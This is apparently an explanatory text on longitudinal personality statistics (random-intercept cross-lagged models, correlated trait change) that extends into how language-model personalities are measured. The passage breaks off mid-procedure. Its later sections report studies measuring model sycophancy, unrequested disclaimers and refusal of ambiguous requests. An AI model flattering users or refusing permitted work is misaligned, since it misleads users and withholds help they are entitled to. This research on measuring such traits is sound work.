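$$x_{it}=\mu_{xt}+I_{xi}+x^{*}_{it}\qquad\qquad y_{it}=\mu_{yt}+I_{yi}+y^{*}_{it}$$

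Here $\mu$ is the average of the whole sample at that wave, $I$ is the person's stable distance from the average (the "random intercept"), and the starred term is a temporary deviation. Only the deviations predict one another:

$$x^{*}_{it}=\beta_x\,x^{*}_{i,t-1}+\gamma_x\,y^{*}_{i,t-1}+d_{x,it}$$
$$y^{*}_{it}=\beta_y\,y^{*}_{i,t-1}+\gamma_y\,x^{*}_{i,t-1}+d_{y,it}$$

The first step is to split each score in the same way as the single kindness rating in the first section, but with a separate sample average for each wave.

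The coefficients have the same names as in the older model but different meanings.

| Quantity | Cross-lagged model | Random-intercept model |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta_y$ | How far people keep their order in depression | How far one person's unusually high or low depression lasts until the next wave |
| $\gamma_y$ | Whether people with lower self-esteem than others later become more depressed, relative to others | Whether a person with lower self-esteem than usual is later more depressed than usual |
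| $\gamma_x$ | The same comparison, from depression to self-esteem | The same comparison, from depression to self-esteem |
| Covariance of $d_x$ and $d_y$ | Whether unpredicted differences in the two occur together | Whether unpredicted changes in the two occur together within a person |
| Covariance of $I_x$ and $I_y$ | Absent | Whether people with lower self-esteem in general are more depressed in general |

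The deviations at the first wave have no earlier wave to predict them, so the model estimates their variances and covariance. If $x$ were honesty and $y$ kindness, the covariance of $I_x$ and $I_y$ would describe the link between the two traits across people. The coefficient $\gamma_y$ would show whether people who had been less honest than usual for a while were later less kind than usual.

The random-intercept model needs at least three waves. Two variables measured at two waves have four variances and six covariances, just enough to estimate the cross-lagged model's ten quantities. The random-intercept model adds three more quantities: the variances of $I_x$ and $I_y$ and their covariance. Three waves provide 21 variances and covariances, which is just enough to estimate the 20 quantities the model then has. The model therefore can't be fitted to the 39% of studies with only two waves.

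The two models are identical if the variances of $I_x$ and $I_y$ are zero, but those variances are usually well above zero. In a study of Tokyo teenagers that Usami describes, stable differences accounted for about 25% of the variance in depressive symptoms at age 10, 55% in sleep duration and 75% in body mass index. The cross-lagged model is therefore likely to be wrong for most characteristics psychologists would call traits.

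### Self-esteem and depression in ten samples

Orth and colleagues fitted both models to ten samples totalling 12,766 people. Most samples had four waves, between two months and two years apart. The table shows the average standardised coefficients, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Path | Cross-lagged model | Random-intercept model |
|---|---|---|
| Self-esteem to later depression | −0.13 (−0.14 to −0.11) | −0.03 (−0.06 to 0.00) |
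| Depression to later self-esteem | −0.06 (−0.08 to −0.05) | −0.04 (−0.07 to −0.01) |
| Self-esteem to later self-esteem | 0.66 (0.60 to 0.72) | 0.24 (0.19 to 0.29) |
| Depression to later depression | 0.46 (0.41 to 0.52) | 0.15 (0.11 to 0.20) |

The cross-lagged model supports the vulnerability hypothesis in every sample, with an effect about twice as large as the scar effect. In the random-intercept model, the two effects are about equal and both are close to zero. The sign changed in two samples. In one of them, 326 young adults in Switzerland, the effect of self-esteem on depression went from −0.19 to a non-significant +0.10. The random-intercept model also fitted the data much better, with an average CFI of 0.988, compared with 0.908 for the cross-lagged model. Values of at least 0.95 indicate good fit.

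The drop from −0.13 to −0.03 probably overstates the difference somewhat. Standardised coefficients in the random-intercept model are in units of people's deviations, which vary less than their full scores. The model also counts errors in answering as deviations. If 10% of the variance in self-esteem scores is error and 60% is stable, error makes up a quarter of the variance in the deviations, which pulls the estimated effects towards zero. A more elaborate model separates error from real fluctuation, but its basic form gave a usable solution in only one of the ten samples.

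Results from other data are mixed. Masselink, Van Roekel and colleagues (2018), in *The Longitudinal Association Between Self‐esteem and Depressive Symptoms in Adolescents*, compared the two models in three samples and found effects of similar size. In their smallest sample, the effect of self-esteem on depression was larger in the random-intercept model, at −0.12 compared with −0.08 (in the original units of the scales). They concluded that low self-esteem may make an adolescent slightly more depressed a year or so later. *Temporal associations between depressive symptoms, self-esteem, and satisfaction with family life*, which covers 15 years, used only the random-intercept model and reported effects of −0.03 and −0.05. Across people, stable levels of self-esteem and depression correlated very strongly, at −0.84, but an unusually bad year for one predicted almost nothing about the other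 at the next wave.

### The dispute over the older model

Lucas (2023) states his conclusion in the title *Why the Cross-Lagged Panel Model Is Almost Never the Right Choice*. *Why Most Cross-Lagged Models Are False* (Replication Index, 2020) reanalyses data from Orth and colleagues and complains that psychologists had known of criticisms of these models since 1980 and ignored them.

Orth and colleagues recommend keeping both models because they answer different questions. Someone studying warm parenting may want to know whether children of warm parents develop higher self-esteem than children of colder ones. The random-intercept model only shows what follows when a child receives more warmth than that child usually does. If parents' warmth hardly changes during the study, the model cannot detect its effect, even if it has affected the children all their lives. Hamaker (2023), in *The Within-Between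 Dispute in Cross-Lagged Panel Research and How to Move Forward*, also reports the argument that many psychological theories are about longer-lasting differences.

This is a limit of the random-intercept model. A lasting effect of warmth would become part of the covariance between $I_x$ and $I_y$, where it would be mixed with everything else that warm families have in common, such as genes, income and good schools. A $\gamma$ near zero would therefore not prove that warmth doesn't matter.

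But the cross-lagged model doesn't solve the problem, because its $\gamma$ contains the same mixture. Children of warm parents may gain in self-esteem relative to others because of the warmth, because of the good schools, or only because one survey measured their usual self-esteem imperfectly, as with Ruth's depression. An interest in differences between people therefore doesn't justify using a model that can't separate these three explanations.

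Orth and colleagues also point out that the cross-lagged model gave more consistent results. Its estimates of the two effects showed no real variation across the ten samples, and the confidence intervals within each sample were about half as wide. Precision is an advantage, but a precise estimate can still be wrong. Self-esteem and depression have a strong stable correlation in most populations, so the false effect would also be much the same in every sample.

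In *A comparison of different approaches for estimating cross-lagged effects* (2022), Lüdtke and Robitzsch confirm with simulations that the cross-lagged model is biased when researchers have not measured every common cause. But models that remove stable differences with an unobserved variable, like the random intercept, are also biased if their assumptions about that variable are wrong. According to Usami, they see more promise in a cross-lagged model that includes scores from earlier waves as well as the last one. This helps because two or three past scores show someone's usual level better than one does. It also allows slow changes to count as changes.

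One assumption is that a person's stable part never changes. Few traits are that stable over ten or twenty years, so some lasting differences between people end up among the "temporary" deviations. The random-intercept model can also produce a stable part that doesn't exist, as Robitzsch and Lüdtke (2024) discuss in *A note on the occurrence of the illusory between-person component*.

A calculation shows how this could happen with three waves. Suppose scores correlate at 0.7 from one wave to the next and at 0.6 over two waves. These correlations fit a population in which 55% of the variance is permanent and a third of each deviation carries over to the next wave. They fit equally well if nothing is permanent, everyone's level drifts slowly (with a carry-over of 0.86), and 18% of the variance is error. By the tenth wave, the correlation with the first would be 0.55 in the population with permanent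 differences and 0.20 in the one without, but a three-wave study can't observe this difference.

Researchers have not settled the dispute, and *Against the ubiquity of the random intercept cross-lagged panel model* is a direct reply to Lucas. The random-intercept model is clearly better for studying what follows when one person departs from their usual level. Neither model is enough for studying effects that build up over many years unless researchers also measure the other things that differ between people.

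### Separating the levels does not establish causes

Rohrer and Murayama think both sides pay too much attention to the two levels. Separating the levels accounts only for stable common causes, not for those that change over time, such as a party that makes people both talkative and happy.

Measuring the outcome later than the predictor doesn't remove confounders either. Rohrer and Murayama point out that the pleasure of having met old friends at the party may last for several days. Talkativeness on the day of the party will then predict happiness the next day, even after a researcher controls for happiness on the day itself. In a panel study of teenagers, their parents' divorce could be such a confounder if it lowered self-esteem within weeks and led to depression a year later.

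The interval between waves also determines which effects a study can find. If a humiliating month makes a student depressed for six weeks, annual surveys will mostly miss the effect. When both variables change within the same interval, the association between those changes appears in the covariance of $d_x$ and $d_y$, which doesn't show which variable affected the other. If one variable affects the other that quickly, the cross-lagged coefficients can also be biased.

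Rohrer and Murayama therefore advise researchers to define the effect they want to estimate before choosing a model. For example, a researcher could ask how depressed students would be in June if a particular course had raised their self-esteem in January, and then decide which common causes to measure and how long to wait before measuring depression.

### One coefficient for the whole sample

The standard random-intercept model gives each person their own $I_x$ and $I_y$ but uses one set of $\beta$ and $\gamma$ for everybody. Its estimates are called "within-person" because they come from variation within people, but they are still averages over people, so even a perfectly estimated $\gamma$ doesn't describe any particular person.

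As in a randomised trial, the average effect can hide large differences between people. The average effect of −0.03 from self-esteem to depression could come from effects of −0.30 in 40% of people and +0.15 in the other 60%. If those effects were causal, raising self-esteem would reduce depression in some of a therapist's clients and worsen it in others.

Moeller describes a proposal, similar to Speelman and McGann's, to report the percentage of individuals who fit the pattern found in the whole sample. A typical panel study has too few waves for that. With four waves, each person provides three steps from one wave to the next, and an equation for that person's depression has three unknowns: a constant, a carry-over from earlier depression and an effect of earlier self-esteem. The equation would usually fit exactly, even if the person's answers were random.

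### Person-mean centring and models for long series

Researchers with diaries or experience sampling have more occasions per person and can use other methods. The simplest is person-mean centring, in which they subtract each person's own average $\bar{x}_i$ from their scores and enter both parts in a regression:

$$y_{it}=a_i+b_W\,(x_{it}-\bar{x}_i)+b_B\,\bar{x}_i+e_{it}$$

The constant $a_i$ can differ from person to person. The coefficient $b_W$ is the average slope within people, and $b_B$ is the slope across their averages. For the three invented typists in the previous section, with speed as $x$ and errors as $y$, $b_W$ would be 0.2 and $b_B$ would be −0.15. The equation is a multilevel model, which treats occasions as grouped within people. A researcher can also let $b_W$ differ from person to person.

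Person-mean centring relates scores from the same occasion, so it does not show which variable changed first. Only people whose $x$ varies contribute to $b_W$. Rohrer and Murayama add that $b_W$ can be a biased estimate of the causal effect if the previous day's scores influence today's.

Dynamic structural equation models combine person-specific averages with effects from one occasion to the next. For depression, the equation for the deviations becomes

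$$y^{*}_{it}=\beta_{yi}\,y^{*}_{i,t-1}+\gamma_{yi}\,x^{*}_{i,t-1}+d_{y,it}$$

The added subscript $i$ means that each person has their own carry-over and cross-lagged effect. The model treats these personal coefficients as draws from a bell curve and estimates its average and spread along with the individual values. If someone has a short or noisy series, their estimates move towards the group average.

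Schuurman illustrates personal coefficients with invented data in which five children rate their enjoyment of reading 70 times. Their carry-over coefficients are 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8. If a child's enjoyment drops by 2 points today, the child with a coefficient of 0.3 will be about 0.6 points below normal at the next rating, and the child with 0.8 will still be 1.6 points below. The average coefficient of 0.54 would predict both children's ratings poorly.

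With 70 ratings, each coefficient has a standard error of roughly 0.1. That is precise enough to distinguish the child with 0.3 from the one with 0.8, but not the child with 0.4 from the one with 0.5. Each child's estimate also depends on the assumption that the coefficient stays the same over all 70 ratings.

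## Long-term studies of whether traits change together

Panel models mostly look for what follows when someone departs from their usual level, but that level can itself shift over the years. Psychologists speak of correlated change when people who rise more than others on one trait also tend to rise more than others on a second. The review *On Correlated Change in Personality* notes that this has received much less attention than other aspects of personality development. Existing studies suggest that several of the Big Five change together, but nearly all of these studies rely on self-reports.

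### Estimating change

A latent growth model gives each person a starting level and a slope for each trait. If $x_{it}$ is the agreeableness of person $i$ after $t$ years, and $y_{it}$ the same person's conscientiousness, then

$$x_{it}=L_{xi}+S_{xi}\,t+e_{x,it}\qquad\qquad y_{it}=L_{yi}+S_{yi}\,t+e_{y,it}$$

Across people, the correlation between $L_x$ and $L_y$ is the level correlation, and the correlation between $S_x$ and $S_y$ is the change correlation. *Modeling Bivariate Change in Individual Differences* applies such a model to personality and life satisfaction. The model estimates each person's true score at each wave from several questionnaire items, which reduces the influence of random error in any one item.

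A latent change model defines a person's factor score at a later wave as their score at the first wave plus a change, and correlates the changes in two traits. It doesn't require change to follow a straight line over time.

Simply subtracting one questionnaire score from another works badly. Most of what a person's two scores have in common is their stable level, which the subtraction removes, while the random errors of both waves remain. If both waves have the same variance and the same reliability $\rho$, and the scores correlate at $r$ over time, the reliability of the difference is

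$$\rho_D=\frac{\rho-r}{1-r}$$

Figures in *Correlated personality change across time and age* (Olaru and Allemand, 2021) show how low the reliability of difference scores can be. In one sample, the conscientiousness scale had a reliability of 0.56, and true scores correlated at 0.78 over four years. Raw scores should then correlate at 0.56 × 0.78 = 0.44, and the difference between them has a reliability of only 0.22, compared with 0.29 for extraversion. The latent changes in these two traits correlated at 0.74, but raw differences would correlate at about 0.74 × √(0.22 × 0.29) = 0.19.

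### The main findings

The largest study that used raw scores is Klimstra, Bleidorn and colleagues (2013), *Correlated change of Big Five personality traits across the lifespan*. It covered 14,886 Germans aged 17 to 96, who answered three questions about each trait in 2005 and again in 2009. For each pair of traits, it defined change as the part of a person's 2009 score on either trait that their 2005 scores on both didn't predict.

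Olaru and Allemand applied latent change models to data from two American panel studies. Midlife in the United States (MIDUS) surveyed 3,250 people three times over 18 years, and the Health and Retirement Study (HRS) surveyed 4,145 mostly older people four times over 12 years. Both asked participants how well 25 adjectives described them.

Olaru and Allemand also review smaller studies. In one, Allemand and colleagues followed middle-aged and older adults for four years. In another, *Long-term correlated change in personality traits in old age* (2008), they followed the older group for 12 years. Mund and Neyer studied young adults, and Mõttus and colleagues studied people in their eighties. The table gives average correlations between pairs of traits, ignoring their signs.

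| Study | People | Years | Level | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allemand and colleagues, 2007 | Aged 42–46 | 4 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Allemand and colleagues, 2007 | Aged 60–64 | 4 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Allemand and colleagues, 2008, without neuroticism | Aged 60–64 | 12 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| Mund and Neyer, without openness | Young adults | 15 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Mõttus and colleagues | Aged 81 | 6 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
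| Klimstra and colleagues | Aged 17–96 | 4 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Olaru and Allemand, MIDUS, without neuroticism | Aged 20–74 | 9–18 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Olaru and Allemand, HRS, without neuroticism | Aged 30–90 | 4–12 | 0.61 | 0.79 |

Soto and John followed 125 women for 40 years from the age of 21 and found no significant correlations between changes in different traits. With so few people, they could easily have missed a correlation of 0.15 or 0.20.

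The next table shows which traits change together. For MIDUS and the HRS, the changes are those over the longest interval.

| Pair | Klimstra: level | Klimstra: change | MIDUS: level | MIDUS: change | HRS: level | HRS: change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion and openness | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| Agreeableness and conscientiousness | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
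| Extraversion and conscientiousness | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Openness and conscientiousness | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| Openness and agreeableness | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Extraversion and agreeableness | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| Neuroticism and each of the others, average | −0.11 | −0.08 | −0.09 | −0.13 | −0.15 | −0.11 |

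Traits whose levels correlate more strongly generally also change together more strongly. In these three samples, neuroticism changes almost independently of the other traits. In the four-year study by Allemand and colleagues, changes in neuroticism correlated at −0.44 on average with changes in the other traits, but this correlation disappeared when they followed the older group for 12 years.

Random error explains part of the gap between the German and American results. For extraversion and conscientiousness, Klimstra and colleagues found a correlation of 0.16, close to the 0.19 that raw differences in the HRS should give. For extraversion and agreeableness, the same calculation gives 0.30, but they found 0.08. The level correlations for this pair are just as far apart, so the questionnaires probably differ in what they measure. The American extraversion scale uses adjectives such as "outgoing"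 and "lively", which may be closer in meaning to the agreeableness adjectives "warm" and "caring" than a German item about being reserved is.

Changes in different traits also seem to be more strongly correlated in older people. In MIDUS, the average correlation between nine-year changes in the four traits other than neuroticism rose from 0.41 at age 25 to 0.76 at age 65. Klimstra and colleagues found little difference between age groups until about 70, and then an increase.

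### A shared component

Change correlations could resemble level correlations simply because both reflect the same shared component. Suppose two traits each consist of a component they share and a part of their own, and that the shared component makes up a fraction $s$ of the variance of each. The level correlation is then $s$. If the shared component correlates with itself at $q$ over the years, and the separate parts at $p$, the change correlation is

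$$\frac{s\,(1-q)}{s\,(1-q)+(1-s)(1-p)}$$

When all components are equally stable, the change correlation equals $s$. When the shared component is less stable than the rest, the correlation is higher. With $s$ = 0.47, $q$ = 0.7 and $p$ = 0.8, it is 0.57, close to the MIDUS average of 0.60.

Olaru and Allemand ran simulations based on this idea and reproduced the results of earlier studies. They point out that the simulations don't show what the shared component is. It could be a common cause, the effects of traits on one another, or a general tendency to describe oneself favourably.

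A passing mood is a less likely explanation. Someone who felt unusually good at the first wave would rate themselves highly on several traits, and all those ratings would later fall together. But such moods should matter less over longer intervals, because lasting change has had more time to accumulate. In the HRS, the variance of the changes in people's scores was roughly 40% larger over 12 years than over four. The average correlation between changes in different traits was 0.79 over four years and 0.80 over 12. If the additional change had been uncorrelated across traits, the correlation would have fallen to about 0.56.

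### Common causes and effects between traits

There is little evidence that adult roles change several traits at once, though many psychologists expect them to. In their view, a first job or a child might make someone more agreeable, more conscientious and less neurotic, because other people reward such behaviour. Klimstra and colleagues found that agreeableness and conscientiousness changed together, but changes in neuroticism were barely related to either. They also suggest that the brain's dopamine system links extraversion with openness, although they didn't measure that system.

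Specific life events seem to explain little of the change in people's personality traits. Oeltjen and Kandler (2026), in *Individual Differences in the Effects of Life Events on Personality Trait Change*, cite an analysis of seven panels with 196,256 people that found only small effects. Their own study followed 623 people for four years, asked about 21 kinds of event, and collected trait ratings from the participants and from people who knew them. Most of the effects appeared in only one of the two kinds of rating. The few that appeared in both included a fall in extraversion after a significant personal failure and a fall in agreeableness after a mental illness. Because the study covered 21 events and six traits, some of the effects are probably due to chance.

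Events could still be a common cause of changes in several traits even if their average effects are small. Divorce might make one man kinder and more careful and another bitter and careless. The average effect on each trait could then be zero, even though the two traits change together.

The traits may also affect one another, as network accounts of personality propose. A woman who becomes more sociable might meet people with unfamiliar interests and grow more open. Klimstra and colleagues controlled for effects of each trait's earlier level on the other trait four years later, and the change correlations stayed almost the same. But, as in other cross-lagged models, that control can miss effects between surveys.

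### Changes in self-image

Someone whose self-esteem rises might start to describe herself as warmer, livelier, more creative and better organised without behaving differently. Nearly all the adjectives for the four traits that change together in the American panels are flattering. But a better self-image should also make people describe themselves as less moody and nervous, and changes in neuroticism were nearly unrelated to changes in the other four traits. A growing habit of agreeing with every adjective could hide this effect, but that habit accounts for only about 5% of the variance in scale scores, according to one estimate that Olaru and Allemand cite.

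People may also fail to distinguish clearly between the traits. If some people treat "imaginative" and "talkative" as much the same compliment, their ratings of the two will rise and fall together. Klimstra and colleagues studied 174 German adolescents at ages 12 and 17. Changes in different traits correlated at 0.29 on average among those with lower verbal ability and 0.18 among those with higher verbal ability. Some scales could also overlap enough to make ratings change together in everyone. In *Basic or Adaptation*, the slopes for agency, which is roughly self-assertion, correlated at 0.90 with those for extraversion and 0.93 with those for openness. Correlations that high make it doubtful that the questionnaires measured separate changes.

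Ratings by friends and relatives offer a better test. If students who become more agreeable really do tend to become more conscientious too, their own reports of the first change should correlate with their friends' reports of the second. A student's self-image can't create that correlation unless it also affects her friend's ratings.

Nguyen, Syed and DeYoung (2022), in *Four types of change and self‐other agreement on change in personality traits*, assessed 259 American students up to four times over a year and a half, and had repeated ratings from an informant for 176 of them. Students and informants agreed well about the students' traits at the start. But no correlation between self-reported change in one trait and informant-reported change in another was significant. The largest that Nguyen and colleagues highlight, −0.19, was between self-reported change in intellect and informant-reported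 change in conscientiousness.

This result doesn't show that correlated change exists only in people's self-image. Students and informants didn't agree even about change in the same trait, so there was little chance of finding agreement across two traits. The average student's traits had barely changed, and slopes estimated over such a short period contain a lot of error. With 176 pairs, a correlation had to reach about 0.19 to pass the study's significance threshold of 0.01. If the true changes correlated at 0.6 but only a fifth of the variance in each set of estimated slopes reflected true change, the observed correlation would be about 0.12, too low to pass.

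Other studies suggest that informants can detect change, at least over longer periods. Nguyen and colleagues cite work by Oltmanns and others on 1,630 older adults, in which self-reports and informant reports of change agreed strongly. This supports the view that single traits change, but not that two traits change together. Lenhausen, van Scheppingen and Bleidorn followed 255 couples for a year and a half and found that people's rank order was about as stable in their partners' ratings as in their own, but this doesn't establish that partners agreed about who had changed. A convincing test would need many informants and a decade or more of ratings, and would correlate change in one trait as reported by one rater with change in another trait as reported by a different rater.

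### Rising together across people, moving apart within them

Even perfectly accurate ratings would leave a further problem. Suppose three people's honesty and kindness change as follows over ten years.

| | Change in honesty | Change in kindness |
|---|---|---|
| Iris | +1 | −3 |
| Omar | +2 | −2 |
| Lena | +3 | −1 |

The changes correlate at +1, yet all three people became more honest and less kind. A change correlation compares each person's change with the average change, which here is +2 for honesty and −2 for kindness. Lena gained more honesty and lost less kindness than average. Olaru and Allemand's models leave out average changes, so their coefficients don't show whether the two traits moved in the same direction in any one person.

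The cause of the correlation matters here, as it does in a single survey. Suppose a course had raised Iris's honesty by two more points, to +3. If honesty makes people kinder, her kindness might have fallen by only one point, like Lena's. But if stress holds back both traits, and Iris just had the most stressful decade and Lena the least, Iris's kindness would still have fallen by three.

A single slope per trait also summarises each person's ten years of change, so it doesn't show whether the two traits changed at the same time. Lena may have become more honest in the first year, after a scandal at work, and less kind in the ninth, while caring for a sick parent.

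### From slopes to one person

Correlated change is still better evidence about an individual than a correlation from a single survey. Genes or upbringing with constant effects can make two traits correlate across people, but they can't make the traits change together in adulthood. Correlated changes are therefore evidence that constant effects don't fully explain the link between two traits, provided the changes reflect more than self-image. Long-term studies also cover the years over which lasting dispositions develop, which diary studies are too short to do.

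Correlations between trait changes also allow a modest prediction. If changes in agreeableness and conscientiousness correlate at 0.58, as in MIDUS, and follow a bell curve, about 70 of every 100 people who gained more agreeableness than average also gained more conscientiousness than average. With Klimstra and colleagues' correlation of 0.25, the figure is about 58.

These predictions are about people who changed in the ordinary course of life, when work, health, relationships and their own wish to improve could each affect several traits at once. They may not hold for someone who sets out to change only one trait.

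## What counts as an individual when language models are compared

Before developers can use studies of people to predict the side effects of training a language model, they have to decide what corresponds to a person. It could be a whole model, one of the characters a model can play, or one of several versions of a model. The same test scores can give a different kind of correlation in each case.

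### Candidates for the person and the occasion

| "Person" | "Occasion" | Human correlation it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Each of several separate models | A repeated run of the same test | Between-person, across the models' averages; within-person, across one model's runs |
| Each persona (character) that one model can play | A conversation | Between-person, across the personas' averages; within-person, across one persona's conversations |
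| Each fine-tuned copy of one model | A test before and after fine-tuning | Correlated change, as in studies that follow people for years |
| One model | A checkpoint, which is a version saved during training | Correlation over time in one developing person |

The choice of individual affects even simple descriptions, such as how stable a trait looks. In *Stable Personas* (2026), researchers had several models play personas that showed a characteristic to different degrees, and scored them in many separate conversations. The persona accounted for about 90% of the variance in scores, and the choice of model for at most 2.6%. The scores therefore look like very stable traits if each persona counts as a person, with an intraclass correlation (ICC) of about 0.9, but like almost pure fluctuation if each model does, with an ICC below 0.03.

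The researchers had designed those personas to differ. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) covers personas defined by attributes such as age, country and political ideology. Over three samples per persona, the ICC for writing-style features averaged between 0.17 and 0.51, depending on the model, so some models barely keep such a persona stable.

Fine-tuned copies of a model come closest to an experiment. They start identical, and a researcher chooses each copy's training data, so any differences between them come from the training or from chance. Checkpoints are weaker evidence, because many behaviours change steadily during training and would correlate for that reason alone.

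Philosophers ask the related question of where a mind would be in such a system, if there were one. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) consider the whole model, the hardware that runs it, and the model's part in a single conversation. They favour the last of these and two alternatives that treat a stable persona as the individual, either within one conversation or across many. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) describes six proposed boundaries for an AI's self, one of which is a whole lineage of models. The relevant individual for predicting the effects of training is the model's set of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, because every later conversation depends on them.

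### Factors across 25 models

Most studies of AI personality treat each model as one individual. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questionnaire items about behaviour typical of chat assistants, such as adding disclaimers that nobody asked for. Each of 25 models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times. A factor analysis of the 240 rating-scale items gave five factors, which do not match the Big Five.

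Contreras also collected 2,500 answers to ordinary requests from the same models. A panel of 151 people rated 300 of the answers, and three AI models rated all of them. The table shows how the scores correlated across the 25 models.

| Factor | Meaning of a high score | Questionnaire and human ratings | Human and AI ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Adapts to the user and engages | 0.18 | 0.59 |
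| Deference | Keeps to the request and withholds judgement | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | Is cautious and refuses ambiguous requests | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | Is original, confident and opinionated | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | Adds disclaimers, preambles and offers | 0.40 | 0.53 |

People and AI judges broadly agreed about how the models behaved, but the questionnaire scores correlated with the human ratings at only 0.09 on average. Claude Opus 4.6 scored far below average for guardedness on the questionnaire and slightly above average in the human ratings. With 25 models, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.2, so the figures for single factors are very uncertain. But noise in the human ratings doesn't explain the low average, because those ratings were reliable enough to allow correlations of 0.55 to 0.78.

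The questionnaire results also depended on the format. The models' order on rating items was unrelated to their order on short scenarios about the same behaviours, with an average correlation of −0.07.

The five factors reappeared when Contreras split the 30 runs into two halves. This shows that the models answered consistently, but both halves contain the same 25 models, so it doesn't show that another 25 would produce the same factors. Contreras also repeated the analysis leaving out one developer's models at a time. Most factors reappeared, but the verbosity factor changed considerably without OpenAI's four models.

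### Why these factors do not show how one model would change

Even a perfectly replicable factor across models could come from their developers' training practices. Suppose 12 models come from companies that train for both caution and deference, and another 12 from companies that train for neither. Caution and deference would correlate strongly across the 24 models. If one company then retrained its model to refuse fewer requests, the model's deference might not change, because it came from a different part of the training data. The developer's choices are a common cause of both traits, much as upbringing can be a common cause of honesty and kindness in people.

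Contreras's data also can't be used to measure correlations within a model. Each item started a new conversation, so a model's answer to one item had no influence on its answer to the next. A model's answers to any two items are therefore unrelated across the 30 runs by design, even if the two behaviours are strongly linked in the model.

Trait correlations within one model can differ by language. Romero, Fitz and Nakatsuma (2024), in *Do GPT Language Models Suffer From Split Personality Disorder?*, gave GPT-3, an early model, all ten items of a Big Five questionnaire in a single prompt, so its answers within a run could influence one another. They obtained 695 completed questionnaires in nine languages. Extraversion and agreeableness correlated at 0.52 overall, but at 0.71 in Chinese, −0.26 in Japanese and −0.33 in Korean. Each of these three languages had fewer than 30 questionnaires, so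 the exact values are unreliable, but the differences are too large to be plausibly due to chance. The overall figure therefore poorly describes the model's answers in Japanese or Korean.

### Response bias and the validity of questionnaires

Differences in how models answer a questionnaire may have little to do with the trait it is supposed to measure. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) examined this by giving a 300-item Big Five inventory to 56 models and comparing their answers with those of 20,993 people.

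The inventory contains both forward items, such as "I worry about things" for neuroticism, and reverse items, such as "I keep my cool". Let $\theta_i$ be the trait level of model $i$, $b_i$ its tendency to choose high or low numbers whatever the question, and $m$ the midpoint of the scale. Its average answers to forward and reverse items are then

$$F_i=\theta_i+b_i\qquad\qquad R_i=2m-\theta_i+b_i$$

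On a scale from 1 to 5, a worrier might average 4 on the forward items and 2 on the reverse items. This gives a trait level of 4 and no bias. A model that averages 4 on both has a trait level of 3, exactly at the midpoint, and a bias of 1. If the trait and the bias are independent, the covariance across respondents is

$$\operatorname{Cov}(F,R)=\operatorname{Var}(b)-\operatorname{Var}(\theta)$$

A negative correlation therefore means that respondents differ mainly in the trait, and a positive one means that they differ mainly in bias. The correlations for the five traits ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 among people and from +0.61 to +0.81 among models. Bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation between models and 9% to 16% between people. Bias was smaller in the ten commercial models than in the others, but still larger than in people on some traits.

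Bias of this size can also create a factor. Suppose a questionnaire uses only forward items to measure two traits that are unrelated across models, and bias makes up 85% of the variance in each score. If each model's bias is the same on both scales, the scores will correlate at 0.85. Contreras worded about half of the rating items in reverse, which guards against this, but few of the reverse items remained in the boldness and verbosity factors.

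Models may still have stable differences despite this result. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had ten models rate more than 100,000 words for qualities such as pleasantness and morality, five times each. They separated a model's general preference for high or low numbers from its reactions to particular words, much as Lakey separated people's averages from their reactions to particular situations. On average, reactions specific to a model and a word accounted for 16.9% of the variance. These reactions also formed a pattern, in that a model's unusual ratings on one quality were easier to predict from its own unusual ratings on other qualities than from other models' unusual ratings. It is not known whether these differences carry over to behaviour.

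Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, compared questionnaire scores with behaviour in tasks that measured risk-taking, social bias, honesty and sycophancy (giving in to the user's opinion). They tested 12 chat models and analysed each one over repeated runs with different prompts and settings. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were significant. Of those, 52% were in the direction expected from human studies, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

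However, the expected directions in that comparison come largely from differences between people, whereas repeated runs of one model are more like one person measured on several occasions. A person could therefore fail this test and still have an ordinary personality. Another result from the same study is harder to dismiss because it comes from an intervention. Instructing models to be agreeable sharply raised their agreeableness scores but barely changed their sycophancy.

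### A model as a store of characters

All these studies treat a model as a single respondent, but it may be more useful to treat it as a population. Developers first train a model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, which produces a base model. Suppose that in one story Linda asks David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants. To continue the story well, the model has to predict what someone like David would do.

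Marks and colleagues conclude that a base model has learned a distribution over personas, including real people, fictional characters and robots. Later training, called post-training, makes some versions of a helpful assistant much more probable than the rest. The trained model still has a distribution, so chance and the content of a conversation affect which version appears.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the characteristics that persist across one speaker's texts, so that persona and situation together predict behaviour. The same persona can therefore behave differently in different situations, which is close to Mischel and Shoda's account of personality. On this view, a single model contains personas that are something like the people in a survey, and researchers can study how traits vary across them.

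### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, carried out such a study inside three models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They worked with activations, which are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. The procedure had five steps:

1. With the help of another AI model, they drew up a list of 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost. They also wrote five instructions for playing each role, and 240 questions that different characters would answer differently.
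2. Each model answered every question under every instruction, which gave 1,200 answers per role.
3. An AI judge checked whether each answer expressed the role, and the researchers discarded those that didn't.
4. They averaged the activations over the remaining answers to get one long list of numbers, or vector, for each role.
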